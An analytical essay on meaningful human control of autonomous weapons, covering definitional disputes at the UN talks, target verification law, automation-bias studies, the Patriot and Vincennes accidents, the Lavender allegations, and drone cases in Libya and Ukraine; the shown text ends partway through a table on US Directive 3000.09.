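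### Is "meaningful" too vague to bind anyone?

Crootof imagined three states that all promise meaningful human control. In one, an informed person approves every action. In another, an operator watches and can veto actions. The third counts the original programming as enough control. All three can sincerely claim to keep the same promise, though they may be using completely different weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, the phrase could become a platitude that only appears to solve the problem.

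Article 36 replied in 2016 that this criticism misses the point, because "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague. The word "meaningful" marked a threshold that states still had to define. In May 2025 Article 36 described such phrases as an "overarching shorthand" for the human element, which more specific rules would have to spell out. It thought the draft the expert group was considering was already doing this.

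The United States answered that a shorthand would confuse the debate because states interpret it differently. It said the group should set out the existing legal rules and specific measures to implement them. Russia also called the draft phrase subjective. South Korea suggested explaining it in a footnote or on a separate page, and Austria proposed an annex with examples of good practice.

Vague rules can still be useful. Crootof cites the existing prohibitions on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" or cause "unnecessary suffering", which are clear in extreme cases but disputed in less extreme ones. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, while the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not. A general rule can also cover technology that its drafters never imagined, and governments often find it easier to agree on a principle before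 working out the details.

Crootof expects states to work out the details of meaningful control through practice, particularly in their legal reviews of new weapons. The states with the most practice will be those that build the weapons, and governments rarely publish these reviews. Without specific rules, a duty of meaningful control could therefore end up close to Russia's position, with each state deciding for itself what control requires, and advocates have more to lose from this than opponents do.

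Crootof would leave the phrase imprecise but have states reject any definition that puts human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. She compares a precision-guided munition with a crewed bomber. The bomber may allow more human control, but the munition is often more accurate and exposes no crew to danger. A definition that required commanders to send the bomber might therefore cause more deaths.

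The floor is sensible for anyone who wants control in order to protect people from harm. But accepting it means ranking safety above dignity, so it is not neutral. An advocate of a ban who thinks no machine should choose whom to kill would reject the floor even if the machine killed fewer people. The floor also depends on evidence about which weapon is safer, and that evidence is still missing for autonomous weapons that target people.

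Article 36 and the United States both want a list of specific measures, so they are closer on this issue than their exchange suggests. They disagree about whether weapons should also have to meet a general standard. The standard would matter most for a weapon that satisfied every item on the list but that nobody could really predict or limit. Other states could call such a weapon illegal under a general standard, but without one they would have to rely on the existing rules of international humanitarian law or negotiate another item for the list.

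## At what point must a human decide, and about what?

An air force wants to fly through enemy radar coverage but doesn't know where the radars are. It releases ten munitions to search 100 square kilometres for an hour and strike anything whose radio emissions match an air-defence radar. People make decisions that shape this attack from years before launch until seconds before a strike. Whether a human controls the attack depends on which of those decisions count.

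The example is imaginary but close to a real radar-seeking loitering munition, the Israeli Harpy. Sari (2026) describes the Harpy in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study of the legal duty to verify targets. According to the manufacturer's account, which Sari draws on, the Harpy compares any emission it detects with a stored library of hostile radar signatures and aborts by itself if the radar stops emitting before impact.

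### From the drawing board to the strike

Engineers make the earliest choices when they decide what the munition can sense, whether it carries a radio link, and what it does when a radar goes silent. If they leave out the link, nobody can call the munition off later.

Testers then measure how often the munition mistakes a civilian emitter, such as a weather radar or a ship's navigation radar, for a military one. Lawyers use the results to assess whether the armed forces may use the weapon at all. But the munition may make far more errors in a port than on a desert test range.

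Programmers and intelligence staff build the target profile. Article 36 pointed out in 2019 that a gun applies force to a "where and when", while a weapon with a target profile applies it to a "what". A gunner has to know where a radar is, but the shell doesn't need a description of it, as a munition with a target profile does. Like the weight that sets off a mine, that description may fit more than the intended targets. Programmers can narrow a radar profile to exclude more civilian emitters, but the munition will then miss more enemy radars whose signals differ slightly from those in its library.

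A commander and planning staff choose the area and time of the attack, and can mark hospitals and other places that the munitions must not strike. An operator launches the munitions. If there is a communications link, supervisors can follow the munitions' reports and abort a strike. Afterwards, analysts examine the damage and may correct the target profile before the next attack.

The UN expert group listed similar phases in 2018. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Swedish research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, criticised a tendency among diplomats to give every phase equal importance. It argued that planners should start from the specific attack and work backwards to what people in earlier phases must provide. If a supervisor must be able to cancel a strike when a ferry appears, engineers have to build a fast enough link,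 and testers have to find out whether it works under jamming.

### Can many people share control?

The researcher Merel Ekelhof has argued since 2017 that the debate should pay more attention to how armed forces actually choose targets. Sari cites her view that many people typically share the work of complying with the law, so that compliance doesn't depend on one person's decision alone.

NATO's procedure illustrates what she means. The alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that its forces may consider. Analysts find possible targets and assemble a folder on each one, other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current, and legal advisers help decide whether an attack would be lawful. A commander approves a ranked list. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the thing in front of them is the target on the list, a step called positive identification.

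If analysts have already located a radar, many people will have considered that particular radar before anyone fires at it. The ten munitions are for the radars that nobody has found. The council, the lawyers and the commander have considered air-defence radars as a kind of target, and perhaps the area, but none has considered the particular radar that a munition will hit. The munition performs the positive identification. Ekelhof's account therefore describes ordinary targeting well, but it is less reassuring about autonomous weapons, which take over the step that connects the earlier work to a real object. She has also warned that a formal positive identification may rest on a single intelligence source that does not show whether the target is lawful.

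A more general objection is that when control is spread over many people, perhaps none of them has it. If a munition destroys a weather radar and kills the technician inside, the engineers can say that it met its specification, and the testers that they reported its error rate. The intelligence staff can say that they built the best profile they could, the commander that her map showed no weather radar, and the operator that the commander ordered the launch. These claims may all be true, even though the group together had enough information to prevent the death, because no single person had it.

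Spreading decisions among several people allows one to catch another's mistake. Boulanin and colleagues accept that control runs along the whole chain of command, and they want safeguards at several points. But they hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use, where people can still make judgements about a specific attack.

An army could partly meet the objection by requiring the officer who authorises the launch to know what the others know. She would need the error rate and test conditions, the known gaps in the profile, and a current map of civilian emitters. The earlier work would then inform her decision instead of replacing it. A court could hold her responsible, but she still wouldn't know whom the munitions would kill.

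### Three kinds of limit

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available safeguards into three kinds:

- Limits on the weapon's parameters restrict the type of target, the area, the duration and the size of the effects, and make the weapon deactivate when something goes wrong. The air force might load only four radar signatures and have the munitions disarm themselves after an hour.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart. The air force can pick an empty region, or clear one for the duration of the attack.
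- Limits through human supervision let people watch the weapon and intervene.

Both sides accept much of this list. The United States' *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), a statement to the UN talks, suggested precautions of all three kinds: warning civilian ships and aircraft, monitoring the weapon, and using mechanisms that destroy or deactivate it.

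A simple model shows how the limits combine:

expected wrongful matches = civilian look-alikes per square kilometre × area × false-match rate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 0.4 civilian emitters per square kilometre that resemble a military radar, and that the munitions mistake 0.5 per cent of them for military radars. An area of 100 square kilometres contains 40 look-alikes, so the expected number of wrongful matches is 0.2 per attack, or one in every five attacks on average. In an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the expected number is 2 per attack. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful match in an attack rises from about 18 per cent in the smaller area to about 86 per cent in the larger one.

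If a supervisor catches half of the mistakes in time, the expected number falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the small area and from 2 to 1 in the large one. The large area with a supervisor is still five times as dangerous as the small area without one. The supervisor would have to catch nine out of ten mistakes to make the large area as safe as the unsupervised small one.

Because the factors multiply, an air force can trade one limit for another. Halving the area protects civilians as much as adding a supervisor who catches half of the mistakes. But it also puts about half of the enemy radars out of reach, if they are evenly spread, so a commander will usually prefer the supervisor unless she expects the enemy to jam the supervisor's link to the weapon.

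Supervision also takes more people than the model implies. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for safely staffing uncrewed systems, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. If each munition counts as a vehicle with one payload, ten munitions need 21 people. That would cancel the saving in personnel that makes autonomy attractive.

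The model has two weaknesses that matter for real attacks. First, mistakes may not be independent, because a profile that misreads one harbour radar will probably misread every radar of the same make. The average of 0.2 could then come from many attacks without a mistake and a few disastrous ones. Second, the model counts only mistakes in identification. If the enemy has parked a real air-defence radar beside a block of flats, the munition may identify it correctly, strike it, and kill more people than it would have killed at the weather station. A better radar profile would not prevent this, because it doesn't describe what is near the radar.

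### The attack under four definitions

The judgment of this attack depends on which of the four purposes of control is applied (dignity, accountability, protecting civilians or military effectiveness). It also changes if the munitions seek people instead of radars, or search for twelve hours instead of one.

| Purpose of control | Radars, one hour | People, one hour | Radars, twelve hours |
|---|---|---|---|
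| Dignity | Fails if the radar has a crew | Fails | Fails if the radar has a crew |
| Accountability | Passes if the officer knew the risks | Passes | Doubtful |
| Protecting civilians | Fails near a port, may pass in empty desert | Fails | Fails unless the area stays empty |
| Effectiveness | Passes | Probably passes | Passes, perhaps more easily |

The original attack does not meet the dignity definition because nobody decided to kill the particular people operating the radar. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for uninhabited military targets such as missiles and drones, so an attack on an automated radar with nobody near it might meet the definition.

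Accountability is easier to satisfy. The officer can fairly be held accountable for taking the risk, because she knew the attack had nearly a one-in-five chance of hitting something civilian and she could have refused to launch.

The risk to civilians depends on where the attack happens. Forty civilian emitters mean that civilians are present, and the ICRC would allow such weapons only where there are none. In a desert with one look-alike for every 250 square kilometres, the same munitions, with no more human involvement, would make a wrongful match about once in 500 attacks.

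If a commander wants the radars destroyed, the attack passes the test when the munitions strike what she meant them to strike. The attack may succeed even if they strike nothing, because the enemy may switch off its radars to save them, which lets aircraft cross the region unseen for an hour.

If the munitions instead home in on the radios that enemy soldiers carry, the targets are people, and the weapon falls short of the dignity definition more clearly than before. Boulanin and colleagues quote Christof Heyns, who told the UN talks in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". They add that such a weapon leaves no room for mercy unless a supervisor steps in.

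The change also undermines the calculation about civilians. A radio keeps transmitting after its owner surrenders, or when a medic picks it up. Even if the false-match rate were zero, because every radio is an enemy radio, the munitions would still kill people whom the law protects. A court could fairly try the officer for these deaths, because she could easily foresee them. An attack can therefore pass the accountability test because it is so obviously reckless, which is a good reason not to use that test alone.

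If the search for radars is extended to twelve hours, the added risk to civilians depends on how much the area changes. If the same 40 emitters stay there all day and the munitions misread the same ones each time, the expected number of wrongful matches remains 0.2. If 40 new emitters arrive every hour, as ships might in a busy strait, the number rises to 2.4. The officer's responsibility also becomes less clear, because by the eleventh hour her map is out of date and the supervisors have probably changed shifts.

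The military case for the longer search is strong, because an enemy can keep its radars off for one hour much more easily than for twelve. Sari cites an estimate that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so a twelve-hour search would take five launches. At each launch, an officer could look at a fresh map and decide again. A munition that stayed up for all twelve hours would remove four of those five decisions, even if its profile, area and error rate were the same.

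### Who selects the target?

The officer selects the target in the sense that she decided to attack air-defence radars in this area, but the munition also selects it, in the sense that it picks out a particular radar. The ICRC (2021) takes the view that the munition selects the target. Ekelhof (2017) similarly distinguished selection as recognising a target from selection as the longer process of planning and developing one.

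Sari thinks both descriptions are incomplete. Military doctrine treats selection as gradually narrowing a large pool of possible targets. People narrow the pool to air-defence radars, then to certain models, then to those inside the area. The munition narrows the remaining radars to one. On this account, no existing weapon selects targets entirely by itself, and the useful question is which parts of the process people have handed over.

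The United States' 2020 statement separated three uses of the technology, and small changes to the example move it from one to another. If analysts have located a radar and the munition only helps to hit it, the machine carries out an intention to strike a specific target. If the munition reports a radar's position to an officer, who then orders a strike, the machine informs a human decision. The original attack is an example of the third use, in which the operator has not expressly intended to strike any specific target or group of targets. For this use, the United States asked when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective, but did not conclude that human involvement was inadequate.

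Whether a treaty applies to a weapon could depend on who selects its targets. Under the expert group's draft of June 2026, a weapon can still be autonomous if people determined its set of potential targets, but not if they determined the "specific target or group of targets". A government could try to claim that its officer had selected a group made up of every hostile radar within 100 square kilometres. One way to test this claim would be to ask the officer how many radars are in the group and where they are. If she can't say, she has chosen a category of target and left the munition to find the individual radars.

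The division of decisions between person and machine can also change while the weapon stays the same. Sari describes an Israeli guided bomb, the SPICE-250, whose operator normally assigns it a particular target. According to press reports of the manufacturer's position in 2019, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack another target if it can't find the assigned one.

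### Can the officer finish checking before launch?

Attackers have a duty to verify their targets. The ICRC wants people to make the legal assessments themselves, and therefore has to place them before activation. Sari argues that this cannot work:

1. The duty concerns the particular thing under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military does not tell anyone whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.
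2. When the officer launches an autonomous weapon, it has not yet found a particular thing to attack.
3. She therefore cannot complete the verification at launch, and the weapon has to complete it.
4. If only humans may perform every legal part of verification, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful.
5. The ICRC and most states do not accept that conclusion, so they should give up the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

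Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that meets the classification. With the Harpy, people do the legal classification beforehand, when they decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the machine does much of the remaining verification.

The ICRC could answer that an officer who knows something about every object in an area also knows it about whichever one the weapon finds. If she knows that every radar in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's air defences, she doesn't need to look at the one that the munition hits. Boulanin and colleagues argue similarly that a user may sometimes reasonably assume, at activation, that everything matching the target profile will be a lawful target, provided that the profile covers only objects that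 are military by nature and their status will not change during the search.

This answer works well for the desert but poorly for the port, where the officer knows that 40 of the emitters are civilian. Sari's argument is therefore stronger against the general claim that humans must make every legal assessment than when applied to the narrow uses the ICRC would permit. In those uses, the officer can know enough before launch that very little is left to the munition.

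Sari thinks the law limits what commanders may delegate. If people could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine, the law requires their involvement, other things being equal. But he would allow a sufficiently reliable machine to do all of the verification where the military disadvantage of involving people would far outweigh the added protection. Much depends on who judges that disadvantage, because an air force that bought the munitions for their speed will often conclude that waiting for a human is too great a disadvantage.

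Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, because it depends on what surrounds the particular radar. Sari sees three ways to handle it. The munition could send its data to a person, who would decide more slowly. It could assess proportionality itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or its programmers could make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would be safer but would rule out many lawful attacks. The last option also requires a munition that can detect the risk. One that senses only radio emissions cannot detect a block of flats beside the radar, so unless it sends its position to someone with a map, a person has to mark the flats as off limits before launch.

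## Does human supervision work in practice?

Advocates of a ban assume that a human decision protects people from wrongful attacks, while opponents assume that machines can choose targets at least as well as people can. Accidents, experiments and current wars provide some evidence about both assumptions, but most of it comes from machines that advise people rather than attack by themselves.

### Two accidents in air defence

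During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame both people and machines. They write that an automated aid made the first error, which went uncorrected because the usual practice was to default to the automatic settings.

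The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria in its software were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The transponder that should have marked the Tornado as friendly probably wasn't working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. The inquiry also criticised their training, which had covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

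A panel of the US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a barrage of missiles, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. The panel wanted operators to be more involved.

The crew decided to fire at the Tornado, so there was a human in the loop. But their decision provided almost no check on the computer that had misclassified the aircraft, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from that computer. A second source of information would probably have protected the Tornado more than another person would.

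The crew of the *Vincennes*, the cruiser that Arkin cited, made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had shown an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported a fighter descending towards them and transmitting a military code. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry concluded that stress had led them to distort the data unconsciously.

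*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The paper says Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but this is probably an overstatement. Aegis displayed the right altitude and code, and the crew had to work out what those readings meant. Although Aegis measured more accurately than the crew did, nobody knows whether its judgement would also have been better.

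Telling crews to trust their machines less would have helped at the Patriot battery but done harm on the *Vincennes*. These two accidents also cannot show how often supervision works, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator decides not to fire at the wrong target.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

The Patriot crew's mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and American air defence, and warned that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors.

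Case studies start from errors, so they can't show how common errors are. Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure this in an experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had to say whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, and parts of the picture were hidden.

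In most rounds, respondents then received a suggestion from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described the team member as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more trusting than none. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent of the time for those who got every one wrong.

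These figures measure deference, not error. About half of the suggestions were right, so many people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake. The differences are also fairly small, and background in AI explains very little of the variation in who changed their answer.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had also attended university and were no older than 25. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where a careful respondent could check the advice against the picture.

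| | West Point cadets | Comparable members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong AI suggestion | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which the AI was right and the person did not switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ because the AI was right in about half of the rounds, and nobody could follow wrong advice in those. The third row is therefore the better guide to what happens when a machine makes a mistake. In that row, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow the wrong advice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a team member described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to civilians.

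The last row probably reflects how Kahn and colleagues counted rounds, rather than the strong distrust of machines, or algorithm aversion, that they see in it. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of those rounds, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. The table lists these rounds as rejections of good advice, although the cadet had nothing to change.

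The result for wrong advice is encouraging for anyone who relies on human supervision, including advocates and the armed forces, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and they were volunteers who earned a little course credit. They were also students at a computer, with no lives at stake.

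Other research suggests that people check more carefully when the task is their own. Among the experiments covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. Targeting officers are experts too, but an officer with a long list of targets to review before the end of a shift may have as much reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

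A more serious problem is that reliable machines may make people worse at supervising them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half of the time, and anyone who noticed had good reason to be careful. An officer whose system is right 95 times out of 100 gets little practice at spotting its mistakes. The table may therefore understate how often supervisors would make these errors with a weapon that an army considers reliable enough to use.

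Neither experiment measured errors of omission, because respondents always got a chance to reconsider after a suggestion. This is a large gap for autonomous weapons. The sailor who watches a ship's defence gun doesn't approve anything, so if the gun turns towards an airliner, the sailor's likely mistake is failing to stop it.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published allegations by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample and found that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong, but approved the system anyway. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike,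 mostly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful.

Lavender was not an autonomous weapon on either account, because people ordered the strikes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The Lavender case does not show how well a drone recognises a tank, for example. But it is directly relevant to whether a person's approval amounts to control, because approval was the only thing that separated Lavender from an automatic system.

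If the allegations are true, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking that the target was a man would have caught cases where a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not cases where the system had mistaken a civilian man for a fighter.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In a footnote based on *Washington Post* reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This would clear the individual officers of rubber-stamping but leave the important decision with their commanders. A commander who lowers the required score adds thousands of names at once, and these are the least certain identifications on the list. A human makes that decision,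 so an official who understands control as carrying out the commander's intention could accept it. Article 36 would object that one judgement was covering far more people than anyone could assess.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the military has not released its records. The most useful number would be the share of recommendations that officers refused. If about one name in ten was wrong, the review may have worked if officers refused about that share, but it was a formality if they refused almost none, however long they spent on each name.

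The same question applies to the American Maven system, whose outdated data probably led to the strike on the school in Minab. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the smaller team handles as many targets, each member covers a hundred times as many. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The time saved may all have come from gathering data, leaving commanders as long to think as before. But a faster supply of targets could easily put pressure on whoever approves them.

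Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from people relying too much on machines, even highly autonomous ones. Opponents of a ban therefore can't cite human approval as proof that a weapon is safe. Advocates have a problem too, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons wouldn't cover systems like Lavender, and an army could avoid its restrictions by having a person approve each attack.

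### Libya and the problem of evidence

There is much less evidence about autonomous weapons themselves. The best-known case is from Libya, where drones pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating soldiers in 2020. After a UN panel of experts described the fighting in a March 2021 report, news outlets around the world said that a killer robot had hunted people down for the first time.

The panel had claimed less than that. It wrote that the attackers used uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, without saying which. It also said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not explain how it knew which mode the attackers had used. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The manufacturer later said the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator tells it to.

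If a drone can work with or without an operator, neither its appearance nor its wreckage shows which mode it was in. The case is therefore good evidence that a weapon of this type reached Libya, but weak evidence that it selected a target there without an operator.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns lock-on drones, which guide themselves only in the last stage, after an operator has marked the target. Major Danylo Polozhukho of Ukraine's 21st unmanned systems regiment said his unit's drones lock on and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not choose targets without an operator. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian news report from 2026, quotes him and adds that Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision to strike.

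Last-stage guidance seems to work well. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in 2025 that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are rough estimates from people close to the war, and no independent body has published a test. Armies and companies that want to buy or sell the technology have reason to quote the best results.

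Even if the figures are right, they don't show that machines choose targets well. Suppose operators launch 100 drones and pick the wrong target for five of them. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, an average of 14.25 drones hit a proper target and 0.75 hit a wrong one. At 75 per cent, 71.25 hit a proper target and 3.75 hit a wrong one. With guidance, five times as many drones hit their targets, but one hit in 20 is still on a wrong target. Civilians may benefit because fewer drones miss and crash into something else, but better guidance doesn't help them when the operator has marked the wrong car.

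In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that his company had gone further two years earlier, in a test of ten small drones. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes and then entered "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) quotes his account at length.

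His evidence is that piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a truck. He concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers, but this was near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers every day. 24 Канал notes that nobody has released footage of the attack. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster ntv, treats the story as a manufacturer's claim, which seems right.

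The test would tell us little about the drones' accuracy even if every detail were true. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica, says it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots. Nobody has said what happened to the other drones, or whether any of them attacked the wrong target. By Kokhanovskyy's description, the only protection for civilians was that the drones searched an area where he expected there to be none. The drones would presumably have attacked a soldier who was trying to surrender.

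### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The *New York Times* reported in August that an AI system had guided the drone in its final seconds. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

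The claim comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, they concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it selected its own target, probably propane tanks. They cited a missing remote-control antenna and a small Nvidia computer of a kind they had also found in other Russian drones. Unencrypted files on such a computer held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

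The missing antenna proves little by itself because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, the drone could have been following a preset route. The code is much better evidence, but the reports leave some doubt about whether it came from the drone that killed the three people. The journalists saw the Nvidia computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Bondar called the computer the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold.

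This evidence is stronger than any from Libya because investigators had hardware and code to examine. But it comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war and has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* repeats Ukrainian intelligence reports about the V2U, another Russian drone that uses an Nvidia computer, and the same caution applies to those reports.

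Even if the investigators are right about everything, the three people died because the drone failed to steer round a building, hit its wall and exploded, not because it mistook them for something else. A better machine would have reached the propane tanks and might have killed more people. Whoever sent the drone had chosen a petrol station in a city, and a more accurate one would only have carried out that choice more reliably. Arkin's hope that machines will fight more lawfully than soldiers depends on who writes the target profile.

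The strike also shows how hard it would be to apply a definition to a real attack. People chose the petrol station, but the drone decided to hit the tanks. A government could claim that its operators had selected the target and the software had merely picked the best place to hit it. On that reading, the drone was no more autonomous than the ones Polozhukho's regiment uses.

Investigators could test such a claim in this case because the Russian designers had left the files unencrypted. Designers could easily encrypt such files, leaving investigators with only a cheap computer that students also buy for robotics projects. Nobody outside the army that launched the drone could then tell what a human had decided.

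### The comparison that nobody has run

To find out whether supervisors help, researchers would have to give the same targets to people working alone, a machine working alone, and people supervising the machine. The aircraft experiments could not do this because their AI was fictional. The researchers chose how accurate it would be, so its accuracy is not evidence about real targeting software. Each accident is a single case involving one crew, and the reports from Ukraine contain no comparison. Nobody has published such a test for a weapon that searches for people.

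Two armies could both truthfully say that a human had approved every strike, yet have very different error rates depending on how attentive their supervisors were. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful supervisor approves 18 of the wrong ones, the same proportion as the young civilians in the experiment, and rejects 100 of the 900 right ones. About 2 per cent of the strikes are then wrong. A tired supervisor approves all of the right targets and 90 of the wrong ones, so 9 per cent of the strikes are wrong, compared with 10 per cent for the machine alone.

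If engineers improved the machine until only ten of its 1,000 targets were wrong, the careful supervisor would prevent about eight wrongful strikes and refuse about 110 lawful ones, provided she stayed equally careful. An advocate of a ban would probably accept that trade-off, since eight wrongful strikes could kill a lot of people. A commander who was losing a battle probably would not, and could argue that the machine had been tested and had an error rate of only 1 per cent. But the best evidence that supervisors stay careful comes from cadets looking at pictures of aircraft, and no army has published a comparable error rate from combat.

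## How do armed forces and AI companies write human control into their rules?

An army can write human control into its orders for each attack, or it can settle much of the question earlier, when it decides which weapons to give its soldiers. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, relies heavily on the choice of weapons. AI companies write limits into their contracts for supplying models, and one of those limits led to a court case in 2026.

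### Which American weapons need senior approval?

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. If the military later substantially changes a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, the weapon needs both approvals again.

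Michael Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision and had written the 2015 paper on meaningful human control with Scharre. He said that laboratory research and field experiments come before the first review and don't need one. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that even the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experimental at the time.

The directive leaves out mines and cyber weapons altogether, and exempts four other kinds of weapon from senior review. Some examples show where the line falls:

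| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed ship's defence gun | No | A supervisor can stop it, and it intercepts objects in a sudden attack |
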